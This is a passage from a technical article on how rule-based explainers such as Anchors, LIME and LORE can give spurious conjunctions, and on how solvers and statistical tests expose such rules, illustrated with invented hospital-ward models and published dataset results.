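This is a precision threshold again, calculated over all possible inputs. With *δ* = 1 it becomes logical sufficiency.

### Minimal rules, and why there can be several

A logically sufficient rule stays sufficient when we add a condition to it. "Raised lactate and 65 or over and diabetes" is therefore also sufficient, and its precision is 100% on any distribution we choose. We cannot filter it out with a precision threshold, even though the model ignores diabetes.

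The three-condition rule is sufficient but not minimal. A sufficient rule is minimal if removing any one of its conditions makes it insufficient. Diabetes is redundant because the rule remains sufficient without it. The rule with only age and lactate is minimal because removing either condition would make it insufficient.

Removing conditions one at a time finds a minimal rule under the logical standard, but not always under a probabilistic one, because adding a condition can lower precision. For one of the six patients with raised lactate whom the model doesn't flag, the empty rule has 78% precision on the ward for the label "low risk", while the rule "raised lactate" has only 12%. The search can therefore stop too early, at a rule where removing any one condition fails but removing two together would succeed. Izza and colleagues found this to be rare in their experiments.

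The table applies these standards to five rules for our patient, who has all four features.

| Rule for "high risk" | Precision on ward records | Precision on altered records | Precision on all 16 inputs | Logically sufficient | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raised lactate | 88% | 52% | 75% | No | No |
| Raised lactate and diabetes | 95% | 52% | 75% | No | No |
| Raised lactate and 65 or over | 100% | 100% | 100% | Yes | Yes |
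| Raised lactate and fast breathing | 100% | 100% | 100% | Yes | Yes |
| Raised lactate and 65 or over and diabetes | 100% | 100% | 100% | Yes | No |

Two rules pass every test, so neither can claim to be *the* reason for the label.

In *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations*, Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022) call a feature necessary if it appears in every minimal rule, relevant if it appears in at least one, and irrelevant if it appears in none. For our patient, lactate is necessary, age and breathing are relevant but not necessary, and diabetes is irrelevant. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) concludes that there is no reason to include an irrelevant feature in a rule, since it cannot change the label once the features of any minimal rule are fixed.

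These categories apply to one patient at a time. The model labels a 70-year-old with normal lactate "low risk", and the only minimal rule for that label is "normal lactate". Age is irrelevant to this patient's label, even though the model uses age for other patients.

A case may have no necessary feature. Huang and colleagues describe a model that gives a positive label when at least two of three features are present. A case with all three has three minimal rules, one for each pair, so no feature is in all of them. The number of minimal rules grows quickly in larger models of this kind. If a model flagged anyone with at least five of ten warning signs, a patient with all ten would have 252 minimal rules.

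We can tell fairly easily whether a feature is necessary by keeping the patient's other values fixed, varying that feature, and seeing whether the label can change. Finding out whether a feature appears in any minimal rule can be much harder. Huang and colleagues prove that this is NP-hard even for models in which raising a feature's value can never lower the predicted class, which means that nobody knows an efficient general method.

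### Two models with identical labels

Precision has a deeper limitation than its choice of cases, as a second invented ward shows. In this ward's records, every patient has either both raised lactate and diabetes or neither. One model flags patients only because they have raised lactate, and another only because they have diabetes.

| Raised lactate | Diabetes | In the records? | Lactate model | Diabetes model |
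|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | High risk | High risk |
| No | No | Yes | Low risk | Low risk |
| Yes | No | No | High risk | Low risk |
| No | Yes | No | Low risk | High risk |

The two models agree on every patient in the records. Call them *f*₁ and *f*₂. For any rule *A* that a patient *x* satisfies, it follows that

P( *f*₁(*z*) = *f*₁(*x*) | *z* satisfies *A* ) = P( *f*₂(*z*) = *f*₂(*x*) | *z* satisfies *A* )

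as long as *z* comes from the records. For a flagged patient, "raised lactate", "diabetes" and "raised lactate and diabetes" all have 100% precision for both models. An explainer that sees only these records and labels has no basis for treating the models differently. If it prints "raised lactate" for both, it is right about one model and wrong about the other. A higher threshold won't help, and neither will more records with the same pattern.

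Cooper and Amgoud give an example in which one feature implies the other, but not the reverse. Suppose a model uses only sex and flags all women. "Pregnant" is then a perfectly precise rule for a pregnant patient, although the model doesn't use pregnancy. They call such a rule superfluous and propose keeping only the rules with the widest coverage. This works here because "female" covers all pregnant patients and other women too. It doesn't work on the second ward, where "raised lactate" and "diabetes" cover exactly the same patients. In such ties, one version of their method keeps both rules and another keeps only one, but neither identifies which feature the model uses.

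Features are rarely identical in real data, but strong correlation can have a similar effect. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) reports that when features are highly correlated, models that rely on them in very different ways can reach comparable accuracy. It also found more disagreement among explanations on such data, and suggests this is because the features can substitute for one another.

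We can tell the two models on the second ward apart with a single query. If we change a flagged patient's record so that she has raised lactate but no diabetes, the lactate model still flags her and the diabetes model doesn't. This combination is the third row of the table, and no patient in the ward's records has it.

### Patients who may not exist

The obvious objection is that no such patient may exist (a pregnant man, for example). The same objection applies to the altered records in Anchors. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) describes the worry about testing a model on "impossible data points". *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck, 2021) adds that we may not care much how a model labels such cases.

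Covering impossible cases can also make rules longer. *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021) shows that methods which ignore known constraints can give unnecessarily long reasons, because the reasons repeat what the constraints already guarantee. In "pregnant and female", for example, "female" is redundant.

Chen and colleagues reply that there are two legitimate questions, one about the model and one about the data. They work with Shapley values, the basis of SHAP's weights, but the same choice applies to rule explainers. In one experiment, they used survey data on 25,535 people to train a linear model to predict death within five years. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. Body mass index got no importance when their method changed features independently, but it got some when the method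 kept the correlations in the data, because it is related to the features the model used.

Each approach did better at a different task. With a model of loan defaults, Chen and colleagues changed the features that each method ranked highest for an applicant. The predicted risk fell much more when they used the rankings from the method that broke the correlations. In a simulation based on leukaemia patients' gene activity, the method that kept the correlations found more of the genes that determined drug response.

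A clinician who asks why the model flagged a patient wants to know about the model, so changing features independently is the better starting point. How much weight the objection deserves depends on why the features coincide. Diabetic patients with normal lactate are common, even if the second ward has none. The two models would give different predictions as soon as one was admitted, so it matters which model the hospital has. If the features are pregnancy and sex, no real patient could receive different predictions from the two models, and the difference between them would show up only through an error in the records.

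### The same features as the model

None of these standards compares a rule directly with the features that matter most to the model. Kozielski, Sikora and Wawrowski (2024), in *Towards consistency of rule-based explainer and black box model*, set out to do this, and they say they know of no earlier research on whether rule models and the black boxes they imitate decide on the same basis. They propose three conditions for an ideal explainer *R* of a black box *M*:

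1. *R* and *M* give every case the same label.
2. *R* and *M* use the same set of features.
3. *R* and *M* rank those features in the same order of importance.

In one study, researchers trained random forests, support vector machines and gradient-boosted trees on 30 datasets, then fitted rules to the models' labels. The rules agreed well with the models on unseen cases. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, averaged 0.82 or 0.83 for each type of model.

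To test the second condition, they compared the features in each rule with an equally long list of the black box's most important features. They divided the number of features on both lists by the number on either:

overlap = | *F*(*R*) ∩ *F*(*M*) | / | *F*(*R*) ∪ *F*(*M*) |

The average overlap was 0.18 for random forests, 0.24 for boosted trees and 0.25 for support vector machines. The median was zero for random forests and support vector machines. Kozielski and colleagues also tested Anchors on 21 of the datasets, and its rules had average overlaps between 0.34 and 0.52.

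A low overlap doesn't prove that a rule is wrong. Suppose lactate is the model's most important feature across the first ward and breathing is second. The rule "raised lactate and 65 or over" shares one feature with the model's top two, out of three distinct features between them, so its overlap is 0.33. The rule is still logically sufficient and minimal for our patient. The importance rankings are also estimates. Kozielski and colleagues got them from SHAP and from permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values and measures how much worse the model performs.

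Even so, an overlap of zero means that the rule leaves out the feature ranked most important. The existence of equally good alternative rules probably doesn't account for all of these cases. The results are reasonable evidence that rules can reproduce a model's labels while relying on different features from the model.

Kozielski and colleagues also built rules by considering features in the black box's order of importance. This raised the average overlap to between 0.68 and 0.76 but reduced agreement with the labels. Part of the gain was to be expected, since they scored the rules against the same kind of ranking they had used to guide the search.

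In one of their examples, a boosted-tree model uses markers on blood cells to predict whether a child with acute lymphoblastic leukaemia has certain genetic abnormalities. For one child whom the model correctly classified as having none, three methods each gave a different rule with 100% precision. The Anchors rule and the rule guided by the importance ranking shared two markers, CD9 and CD123. The third rule, from a standard rule learner, used only CD20 and CD13, which were in neither of the others.

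### What a label leaves out

A rule can satisfy the logical standards and still omit most of what determined a patient's risk, because those standards concern only the label. Suppose the model on the first ward estimates a probability and flags anyone at 20% or more. It estimates a risk of 21% for patients with raised lactate and only one of the other two signs (age or fast breathing), 90% for patients with all three, and less than 20% for everyone else. The labels are then the same as before.

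The rule "raised lactate and 65 or over" is still logically sufficient and minimal. It covers 32 patients, of whom 18 have an estimated risk of 21% and 14 have an estimated risk of 90%. Our patient is one of the 14. Without her fast breathing, her estimated risk would be 21%, but an explainer that uses only the label would treat her breathing as redundant.

Wang and colleagues make this criticism of what they call same-decision probability, which is precision measured on the real distribution of cases. They note that doctors care more about a patient's odds of having cancer than about a yes-or-no decision. Their alternative is the expected prediction, which is the average of the model's probability *p* over the cases that satisfy the rule:

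expected prediction(*A*) = E[ *p*(*z*) | *z* satisfies *A* ]

The expected prediction for "raised lactate and 65 or over" is (18 × 21% + 14 × 90%) / 32, or about 51%. Adding "fast breathing" raises it to 90%, while precision stays at 100%. Wang and colleagues look for the rule with the highest expected prediction within a set number of conditions, so if three conditions were allowed, adding fast breathing would improve the rule by their criterion.

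They also show how the two measures are connected. If *T* is the cutoff and *U* is the highest probability the model can give to a case that satisfies the rule, then

precision(*A*) > ( expected prediction(*A*) − *T* ) / ( *U* − *T* )

With an expected prediction of 51%, a cutoff of 20% and a maximum of 90%, the formula guarantees a precision of more than 44%. The true precision is 100%, so the guarantee can be loose. Conversely, a precision of 100% guarantees only that the expected prediction is at least 20%.

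Computing the expected prediction requires the model's probabilities as well as its labels, and a good estimate of how patients' features occur together. The average can also mislead a clinician who reads it as one patient's risk, because none of the 32 patients has a risk near 51%.

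## How do spurious conjunctions arise?

A rule can pass an explainer's precision test and still misdescribe the model for at least five reasons. Features may occur together, so a rule can cite one when the model uses another. One label may be so common that almost any rule predicts it. The search may try so many rules that some pass by chance. The sampling may create patients who could not exist. Coarse bins and a greedy search can also leave unnecessary conditions in a rule. Some explainers are more prone to one of these problems than to others, and sampling that protects against one can make another worse.

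Most of the examples below use a precision threshold of 95% and the invented ward model, which flags patients who have raised lactate and are either at least 65 or breathing fast.

### Proxies

Consider the rule "65 or over and diabetes, therefore high risk". The model does not use diabetes. It also never flags anyone with normal lactate, which the rule leaves out. But for patients who are 65 or over, the model's label depends only on lactate, so

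precision(65 or over and diabetes) = P( raised lactate | 65 or over and diabetes )

If half of the ward's patients have raised lactate, regardless of age or diabetes, the rule's precision is 50% and it fails. But suppose another ward admits older diabetics mostly when their lactate is raised, so that 48 of its 50 older diabetics have it. The precision there is 96% and the rule passes. Diabetes has become a proxy for raised lactate because the two occur together in that ward. If the hospital later admitted older diabetics for other reasons too, the rule's precision would fall, even if the model had not changed.

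A rule that omits something the model requires can't have a precision above the share of the patients it covers who meet that requirement. A proxy therefore has to be very strong to give a rule high precision on its own, but it can be much weaker if the rule already includes most of what the model requires. On the original ward, "raised lactate" had a precision of 88%, and adding diabetes raised it to 95% because five of the six exceptions were not diabetic.

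Proxies mainly affect explainers that measure precision on real records. Anchors instead overwrites the rule's features in randomly chosen rows, which breaks the link between diabetes and lactate. On a ward where half of all patients have raised lactate, Anchors would estimate the precision of "65 or over and diabetes" at about 50%, even if nearly all the older diabetics there had raised lactate.

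Globally consistent rules preserve the link between a proxy and the feature it stands in for, so they exclude the proxy only if the records include an exception to that link. If 96% of older diabetics have raised lactate, a dataset with ten older diabetics has a 66% chance (0.96¹⁰) of containing no exception. With 50 the chance is 13%, and with 100 it is less than 2%. More records therefore help to exclude an imperfect proxy, but they can't exclude a perfect one because it has no exceptions.

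Rudin and Shaposhnik, who proposed these rules, acknowledge this. In the 2019 version of their paper, they imagine a model that predicted default for all 500 people with a credit history shorter than five years. They note that a rule stating this would be true whether or not the model used the length of credit history. They call their rules "summary-explanations" to avoid suggesting that a rule explains the model.

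Rudin and Shaposhnik also give a more contentious example. Race is correlated with age and criminal history in data on reoffending, so a rule based on race can predict the output of a model that does not explicitly use race. They argue that the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake in its 2016 investigation of COMPAS, a risk score used in the US justice system. Their point is relevant to the rearrest rule that Ribeiro and colleagues took as evidence of unfairness. Because Anchors breaks the links between a rule's features and the rest of the record, race in that rule could not easily have stood in for a feature outside it. The rule is therefore somewhat better evidence than one mined from real records, although race could still be an unnecessary condition.

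### Base rates

Suppose a model labels 960 of a hospital's 1,000 patients low risk. The empty rule then passes a 95% test for any of those 960, because it is right 96% of the time. Any condition unrelated to the label, such as having been born in spring, also passes, because the model will label about 96% of the patients born in spring low risk.

A rule can meet the precision threshold even when its condition is associated with the opposite prediction. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have diabetes and the model flags nine of them as high risk, or 4.5%. It flags 31 of the other 800, or 3.9%. Patients with diabetes are slightly more likely to be flagged, yet the rule "diabetes, therefore low risk" has a precision of 95.5%. A clinician could reasonably take this rule to mean that the model treats diabetes as protective.

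Any condition that at least 800 of the 1,000 patients satisfy must have a precision of at least 95%. In the worst case, exactly 800 patients satisfy it and all 40 flagged patients are among them, so the precision is 760/800, or 95%.

An empty rule from Anchors is arguably the most accurate answer available, even though it looks like a malfunction, because the label meets the precision threshold without any conditions. Software that always prints at least one condition is riskier, because that condition may be unrelated to the label.

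Comparing a rule's precision with the label's overall share exposes the problem. Data miners call the ratio of precision to that share lift, one of the measures Webb (2006) uses in *Discovering significant rules*. In this hospital, 97% precision is close to worthless for a rule that predicts "low risk", where the lift is 1.01, but impressive for one that predicts "high risk", where the lift is about 24.

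Rules for high-risk patients have the opposite difficulty, since they must raise precision from 4% to 95%. Developers sometimes balance their data so that each label makes up half, which makes the threshold much easier to reach. Suppose 38% of flagged patients and 2% of unflagged patients satisfy a rule. On balanced data,

precision = (0.5 × 0.38) / (0.5 × 0.38 + 0.5 × 0.02) = 95%

In the hospital, where the model flags 4% of patients,

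precision = (0.04 × 0.38) / (0.04 × 0.38 + 0.96 × 0.02) = 44%

The rule passes on the balanced data but is wrong for most of the hospital's patients who satisfy it. LORE's balanced neighbours have the same effect. They prevent empty rules for common labels, but rules for rare labels may be much less precise on a ward than among the neighbours.

Chen, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Regional Explainability by Automatic and Model-agnostic Rule Extraction*, argue that methods aiming for good overall performance give poor rules for rare groups, such as patients with a particular disease. Their method searches for rules for one chosen group and adds a condition only if it raises the rule's precision. This requirement would exclude "diabetes, therefore low risk", because diabetes lowers precision from 96% to 95.5%. It is less effective against a condition unrelated to the label, which will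 raise the measured precision by chance about half the time.

### Searching through many rules

Chance matters more as the number of candidate rules grows. If a patient has 30 binned features and each supplies one condition, the patient satisfies 4,060 different three-condition rules. Suppose each rule covers 20 records, and the model's true rate of agreement with each is 80%. The probability that all 20 records agree with a given rule is 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%, so

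expected number of perfect rules = 4,060 × 0.8²⁰ ≈ 47

An explainer that searches these records for a perfect rule will probably find one, although no rule has a true precision above 80%. If it accepts 95% precision, or at least 19 of the 20 records, about 281 rules are expected to pass. Many of the rules share conditions and records, so those that pass by chance will tend to come in clusters, but this doesn't change the expected number.

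The problem is worse for longer rules because there are more of them and each covers fewer records. The same patient satisfies 27,405 four-condition rules. If each covered ten records, again with true agreement of 80%, about 2,900 would show perfect agreement by chance.

Statisticians call this the multiple testing problem. It produces false discoveries, which Hämäläinen and Webb (2017), in *A Tutorial on Statistically Sound Pattern Discovery*, define as patterns that appear in a sample but don't hold in the population it came from. Webb generated 100 datasets, each with 10,000 records of 100 random yes-or-no variables. The variables were unrelated, so every rule was false. He asked a rule-mining program for the best 1,000 rules in each dataset and tried three simple filters. One removed redundant rules, another required each rule to outperform its simpler versions, and the third used a significance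 test at the usual 5% level. With each filter, the program still found 1,000 rules in every dataset.

Webb's example of an irrelevant condition is the rule "pregnant and data miner, therefore oedema" (swelling caused by fluid). Being a data miner has nothing to do with oedema, so the rule is about as precise as "pregnant, therefore oedema". In any one sample, its precision will be slightly higher or lower than the simpler rule's. A filter that requires some improvement in precision therefore keeps almost half of such rules. Requiring a larger improvement would remove more of them, but it would also remove many rules whose conditions do matter.

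He therefore tests whether each condition improves the rule by more than chance would explain. Among the 50 patients with raised lactate in the ward's records, the model flags 19 of the 20 diabetics and 25 of the 30 others. If diabetes made no difference, a gap at least this large in favour of diabetics would arise by chance about 22% of the time, so the test rejects diabetes as an addition to the rule. The model also flags all 32 patients aged 65 or over, but only 12 of the 18 younger ones. If age made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance only about 0.1% of the time, so the test accepts age.

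The result for age depends on how many rules the search considered. The standard correction, known as the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% cutoff by the number of tests. With 4,060 candidates, the cutoff is about 0.001%, and age no longer passes even though the model does use it. The cutoff is even smaller for larger searches. For a retailer's dataset with 16,470 items, Webb counted 1.66 × 10²³ possible rules with up to five conditions each, which gives a cutoff of about 3 × 10⁻²⁵.

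van Leeuwen and Ukkonen, in *Expect the Unexpected*, credit Webb with pointing out that the correction must count every pattern the search could have returned, and not just those it did return. The price is that real patterns can be lost. Webb (2008), in *Layered Critical Values*, reduces this loss by applying different cutoffs to different parts of the search space. Another option in his 2006 paper is to search one half of the data and test the resulting rules on the other half. The correction then counts only the rules that reached the second stage, but each stage has fewer records to work with.

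We could also shuffle the model's labels among the patients and rerun the search to estimate how many perfect rules arise by chance. Webb objects that one shuffle cannot represent every kind of false rule. Shuffling the labels tests whether "pregnant and data miner" has any relation to oedema, which it does because of pregnancy. To test "data miner" alone, we would have to break its links to pregnancy and oedema while preserving the link between those two. *Multiple Hypothesis Testing in Pattern Discovery* (2009) later proposed a way to calculate valid *p*-values for patterns from randomised data, however many patterns are possible.

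### Why fresh samples help

Unlike a method that mines fixed records, Anchors can test a rule further by generating new cases and having the model label them. Ribeiro and colleagues stress that their search does not assume a dataset in advance. If a rule agrees with the model on all 20 cases tested, a standard 95% confidence bound puts its true precision at 86% or higher, which is not enough for a 95% threshold. For a single rule chosen in advance, the bound reaches 95% after 59 cases without an exception. Allowing for 4,060 candidate rules raises this to 221 cases.

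Anchors calculates its bounds differently, but the principle is the same, and a rule with a true precision of 80% is very unlikely to hold in all of 221 fresh cases. According to Seldon's *alibi.explainers.anchors.anchor_base module* reference page, the number of candidate rules is one of the inputs to the function that sets the width of the bounds, so the calculation can account for how many rules are being compared. A method that mines a fixed set of records can't draw more cases, so if only 20 records satisfy a rule, it can check the rule only against those 20.

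But the guarantee applies to each explanation separately, so an accepted error rate of 10% allows up to 100 of every 1,000 patients to receive a rule below the threshold. The altered cases also recombine values from a single reference dataset. If only a few rows satisfy a rule, the values for its features come from those few, and drawing 10,000 altered cases won't make those rows more representative.

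Preferring rules that many records satisfy partly protects methods that mine fixed records. In the example above, if each of the 4,060 rules covered 51 records instead of 20, the expected number of perfect rules would drop from 47 to less than 0.05. On Rudin and Shaposhnik's credit data, the version of their method that works without bins returned rules covering 1,020 records on average, and chance cannot plausibly explain agreement among that many records.

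One in 20 of their rules covered only about 13 records or fewer, and a rule with true agreement of 80% would match all 13 about one time in 18. Because the search chooses among many rules, those covering the fewest records deserve little confidence. Average coverage hides these rules, so each rule should be reported with the number of records it covers.

None of these statistical safeguards removes proxies. If 96% of older diabetics everywhere had raised lactate, the rule "65 or over and diabetes" would hold in the wider population. It would therefore not be a false discovery in Hämäläinen and Webb's sense, and a larger sample would only make it look more reliable.

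### Impossible and unlikely patients

Breaking the links between features protects Anchors from many proxies, but it also creates patients who could not exist. Suppose a model flags an inpatient who is on a ventilator. The hospital has 1,000 records, 300 of them for outpatients, none of whom are on ventilators. Among real patients, the rule "on a ventilator, therefore high risk" has a precision of 100%.

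To test this rule, Anchors sets the ventilator feature to "yes" in rows drawn from the whole dataset. About 30% of the altered cases are ventilated outpatients, whom the model doesn't flag, so precision is about 70%. The search then adds "inpatient", and precision rises to 100%. The extra condition accurately describes the model's formula, but a clinician learns nothing from it because every real ventilated patient is already an inpatient.

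A real model may have no such formula, and its prediction for a ventilated outpatient may be close to arbitrary. The extra condition would then serve only to exclude such predictions. A small share of impossible cases can cause this. If the model gives all of them the other label, a rule that is perfect on real patients fails a 95% test once impossible cases exceed 5% of the sample. If it gives half of them the other label, the limit is 10%.

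The same sampling can have the opposite effect and hide a missing condition. Imagine a model that flags patients with raised lactate unless they are already in intensive care, where staff are watching them anyway. Of the hospital's 1,000 patients, 40 are in intensive care. Of the 50 with raised lactate, 20 are. For a flagged patient on an ordinary ward, consider the rule "raised lactate, therefore high risk":

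- On real records, the model flags 30 of the 50 patients who satisfy it, so its precision is 60%.
- On altered records, only 4% of cases are in intensive care, as in the hospital as a whole, so its precision is 96%.

The rule passes even though it omits a condition that changes the label for two in five of the patients it covers. The altered patients could all exist, but they occur in the wrong proportions.

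LORE can have both problems too. It selects for cases close to the patient, but this doesn't exclude the ventilated outpatient, who differs from a ventilated inpatient in only one feature and so counts as very close.

*GANchors* (David, Keane and Noh, 2019) gives some idea of the size of the effect, using a classifier of handwritten digits. For images, Anchors divides the picture into segments, keeps those in the rule, and fills the rest with parts of other pictures. The results often look like nothing in the training data. *GANchors* instead fills the gaps with plausible digits, using a generative network (a model trained to produce realistic images). David and colleagues explained one image of each digit three times, dividing each image into 15 segments. Rules from the original method contained 4.2 segments on average, compared with 1.87 and 1.63 for two versions of the realistic method.

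The shorter rules also had slightly higher precision, but the two methods measured precision on different images, so the comparison doesn't show which rules match the model more closely. David and colleagues acknowledge that realistic filling "weakens the explanation" in one respect. If the visible segment is a curve found only in a handwritten 2, the network will always complete it as a 2, and the classifier will label it correctly whichever part of the digit it relies on. The segment may then be a proxy for pixels outside it. The rules are probably shorter partly because unnecessary segments were removed and partly because proxies replaced necessary ones.

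Ribeiro and colleagues defended the use of unrealistic images in their 2016 paper, arguing that they give more robust explanations than hiding parts of the picture behind grey or dark patches. In their example, the classifier still predicted "zebra" when the animal didn't have four legs or even a head, which tests on whole zebras alone could not have shown.

For clinical data, it is probably safest to measure precision on both real and altered records and look into any large difference. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Epistemic Uncertainty in Local Rule-Based Explanations*, Bobek and Mozolewski (2026) check whether two rules conflict by counting only real records that satisfy both, to avoid "phantom conflicts" in regions where no data exist. This approach is sensible for conflicts that real patients might encounter, but real records alone would not reveal a proxy.

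### Coarse bins

Binning can bring proxies back into Anchors. Suppose a model uses only lactate and flags every patient above 4.0. The top bin is "above 2.4", so the search can't use the true threshold. Of the 50 patients in that bin, 30 are above 4.0. Half of the 50 have low blood pressure, and 24 of those 25 are above 4.0, so adding low blood pressure to the rule raises its precision from 60% to 96%.

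For a patient with low blood pressure and a lactate of 5.0, the rule "lactate above 2.4" has a precision of 60%. When the search adds "low blood pressure", Seldon's version of Anchors copies both values from real rows that satisfy both conditions. The lactate values then come from the 25 patients with low blood pressure, 96% of whom have a lactate above 4.0. The rule "lactate above 2.4 and low blood pressure" therefore passes, although the model ignores blood pressure.

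The second condition in effect selects higher values within the bin. A cut at 4.0 would give a correct rule with one condition. This rule is spurious in both ways a conjunction can be, since it includes a feature the model ignores and omits the threshold that determines the label. Testing the rule by dropping "low blood pressure" would not reveal the error, because precision would fall from 96% to 60% and the condition would seem essential.

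Race could have entered the rearrest rule of Ribeiro and colleagues in this way, because "one to five priors" is also a bin. If the model gave more weight to five prior offences than to one, and black men in the data tended to have more priors within that range, adding race to the rule would raise its precision even if the model did not use race. Their paper does not include the figures needed to check this.

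Chen, Cui and colleagues similarly object that binning each feature separately implicitly assumes that features are independent. Their method instead chooses the range for each new feature using the cases that satisfy the rule so far. Rudin and Shaposhnik recommend avoiding bins where possible. On their credit data, rules averaged just under three conditions with bins and 2.14 without, and the rules without bins covered more people. Different algorithms produced the two sets of rules, and one had a time limit, so bins may not account for the whole difference.

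### Greedy search

A greedy search chooses the best condition at each step without revisiting earlier choices, so a condition that was useful at first may be unnecessary by the end. For example, another invented model flags patients who have raised lactate and fast breathing, and patients aged 65 or over who have low blood pressure. The four features are unrelated. Raised lactate, fast breathing and low blood pressure each occur in 30% of patients, and half of the patients are 65 or over.

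Our patient is 50 and has raised lactate, fast breathing and low blood pressure. The model flags her because of her lactate and breathing. Her blood pressure makes no difference, since she is under 65. The search nevertheless proceeds as follows:

1. Low blood pressure alone has a precision of 54.5%, against 40.5% for raised lactate or fast breathing, so the search chooses low blood pressure.
2. Adding raised lactate or fast breathing raises precision to 65%. The two tie, and the search takes one of them.
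3. Adding the other raises precision to 100%, and the search stops.

The resulting rule is "low blood pressure and raised lactate and fast breathing", in which low blood pressure is redundant. Low blood pressure had the highest precision at the first step because half of all patients are 65 or over, although this patient is younger. A clinician might conclude that treating her blood pressure would lower her predicted risk, but the prediction would stay the same.

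With Alibi's default of one candidate, the beam search would not try "raised lactate and fast breathing" at the second step. A search that keeps ten candidates would have tried that rule, which already has 100% precision. A tree-based explainer can produce the same error, because a tree that splits first on blood pressure puts that condition into every rule below it.

Chen, Cui and colleagues acknowledge that choosing features greedily may miss the best rule, but they suggest that it finds the best one when features are independent. In this example, the search goes wrong even though the features are independent among patients as a whole, because the model combines them. Among flagged patients, the features are strongly related, since those without low blood pressure must have both raised lactate and fast breathing.

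### Telling the mechanisms apart

Several of these problems can affect a single rule at once. For example, a rare label leads to long rules, which cover few records and are therefore more likely to succeed by luck. The table gives the most direct test for each problem.

| Mechanism | Symptom | Test that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Proxies | High precision on real records but much lower on altered records or at another hospital | Change the suspected proxy while keeping all other values fixed, and see whether the label ever changes |
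| Base rates | Precision close to the label's overall share, or a rule with no conditions | Compare the rule's precision with that of the empty rule |
| Searching many rules | Perfect agreement on a small number of records, often with several equally good rivals | Measure precision again on cases that the search did not use |
| Impossible patients | A condition that everyone who satisfies the rest of the rule already meets | Remove the condition and measure precision on real records |
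| Unlikely patients | High precision on altered records but much lower on real ones | Measure precision on real records, then look for what the exceptions have in common |
| Coarse bins | A condition that seems essential, beside a wide range for another feature | Change the suspect condition while holding the other feature at its exact value |
| Greedy search | A long rule whose early conditions add nothing once the later ones are in place | Remove each condition in turn and measure precision again |

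## How often do rules fail when checked against the model itself?

Two kinds of test can measure how common spurious rules are without asking anyone whether an explanation looks right. One uses a solver, a program that searches for any input that satisfies the rule but gets a different label from the model than the rule predicts. The other gives the explainer a problem whose relevant features researchers already know, and checks whether the rule names them. On four of the five datasets in the main solver study, most of the rules from Anchors had at least one exception. Exceptions seem to be much rarer among real people, though, and researchers disagree about how much they matter.

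### Searching for a counterexample

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, checked explanations of boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. They used a solver, a program that decides whether a list of logical and arithmetic constraints can all hold at once. They turned each path through each tree into a constraint, such as "if the animal has a tail, its amphibian score is −0.0547". To check a rule, they added its conditions and required a label other than the one the rule predicts to have the highest total score. If the solver finds values that satisfy all the constraints, those values are a counterexample. If it proves that none exist, the rule is logically sufficient.

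Their worked example is a small model that sorts animals into seven classes. The model labels a pit viper a reptile, and Anchors explains this with four conditions: no hair, no milk, no fins and a condition about teeth. A toad meets all four, but the model labels it an amphibian.

| Animal | Tail | Venomous | Amphibian score | Reptile score | Model's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pit viper | Yes | Yes | −0.0547 | 0.0290 | Reptile |
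| Toad | No | No | 0.0079 | −0.0445 | Amphibian |

If the toad had either a tail or venom, the model would label it a reptile, but the rule mentions neither. It does mention hair and teeth, which the model's formula doesn't use. The rule is therefore spurious both because it omits relevant conditions and because it includes irrelevant ones.

Ignatiev and colleagues then repaired the rule. The new version has six conditions: a tail, a backbone, no feathers, no milk, no fins and no legs. The model labels every possible animal that meets them a "reptile", venomous or not, so the rule leaves out venom even though venom raised the pit viper's reptile score.

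### Results on five datasets

For the main study, Ignatiev and colleagues trained boosted trees on five datasets. Three of them (income, loans and rearrest) come from the original tests of Anchors. The other two are COMPAS, which concerns reoffending, and a German credit dataset. Each model had 50 trees per class, and each tree was at most three questions deep. They explained every distinct record with Anchors and with LIME, and sorted the explanations into three groups:

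- An *optimistic* explanation has at least one counterexample, so it promises more than the model delivers.
- A *pessimistic* explanation has no counterexample, but would still have none if we removed some condition.
- A *realistic* explanation has no counterexample, and removing any condition would create one.

In the terms used earlier, an optimistic rule is not sufficient, a pessimistic rule is sufficient but not minimal, and a realistic rule is both sufficient and minimal.

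| Dataset | Distinct records | Anchors: optimistic | Anchors: pessimistic | Anchors: realistic | LIME: optimistic | LIME: pessimistic | LIME: realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (adult) | 5,579 | 80.5% | 1.6% | 17.9% | 61.3% | 7.9% | 30.8% |
| Loans (lending) | 4,414 | 3.0% | 0.0% | 97.0% | 24.0% | 0.4% | 75.6% |
| Rearrest (recidivism) | 3,696 | 99.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 94.1% | 4.6% | 1.3% |
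| COMPAS | 778 | 84.4% | 1.7% | 13.9% | 71.9% | 20.6% | 7.5% |
| German credit | 1,000 | 99.7% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 85.3% | 14.6% | 0.1% |

Rule length accounts for much of the difference between datasets. On German credit, which has 21 features, the shortest rules that guaranteed the label averaged 6.3 conditions, but Anchors' rules averaged only 2.2. On the loan data, the shortest rules that guaranteed the label averaged 1.4 conditions, and Anchors' rules averaged 1.3. A risk classifier that depends mainly on one or two measurements may therefore resemble the loan model, while one that relies on dozens of features may resemble the German credit model.

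The comparison between LIME and Anchors is biased towards LIME, which looks slightly better on four of the datasets. LIME requires the user to set how many features it returns, and Ignatiev and colleagues used the number in a minimal sufficient rule for the same record, which was nine on average for German credit. Anchors sets the length of its rules itself, and they were usually too short to guarantee the label.

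The low pessimistic figures for Anchors can understate how often its explanations contain irrelevant conditions, because an explanation with a counterexample counts as optimistic even if it also contains irrelevant conditions, as the pit viper's rule did. On German credit, only three of Anchors' 1,000 explanations had no counterexample, and two of those three contained a redundant condition.

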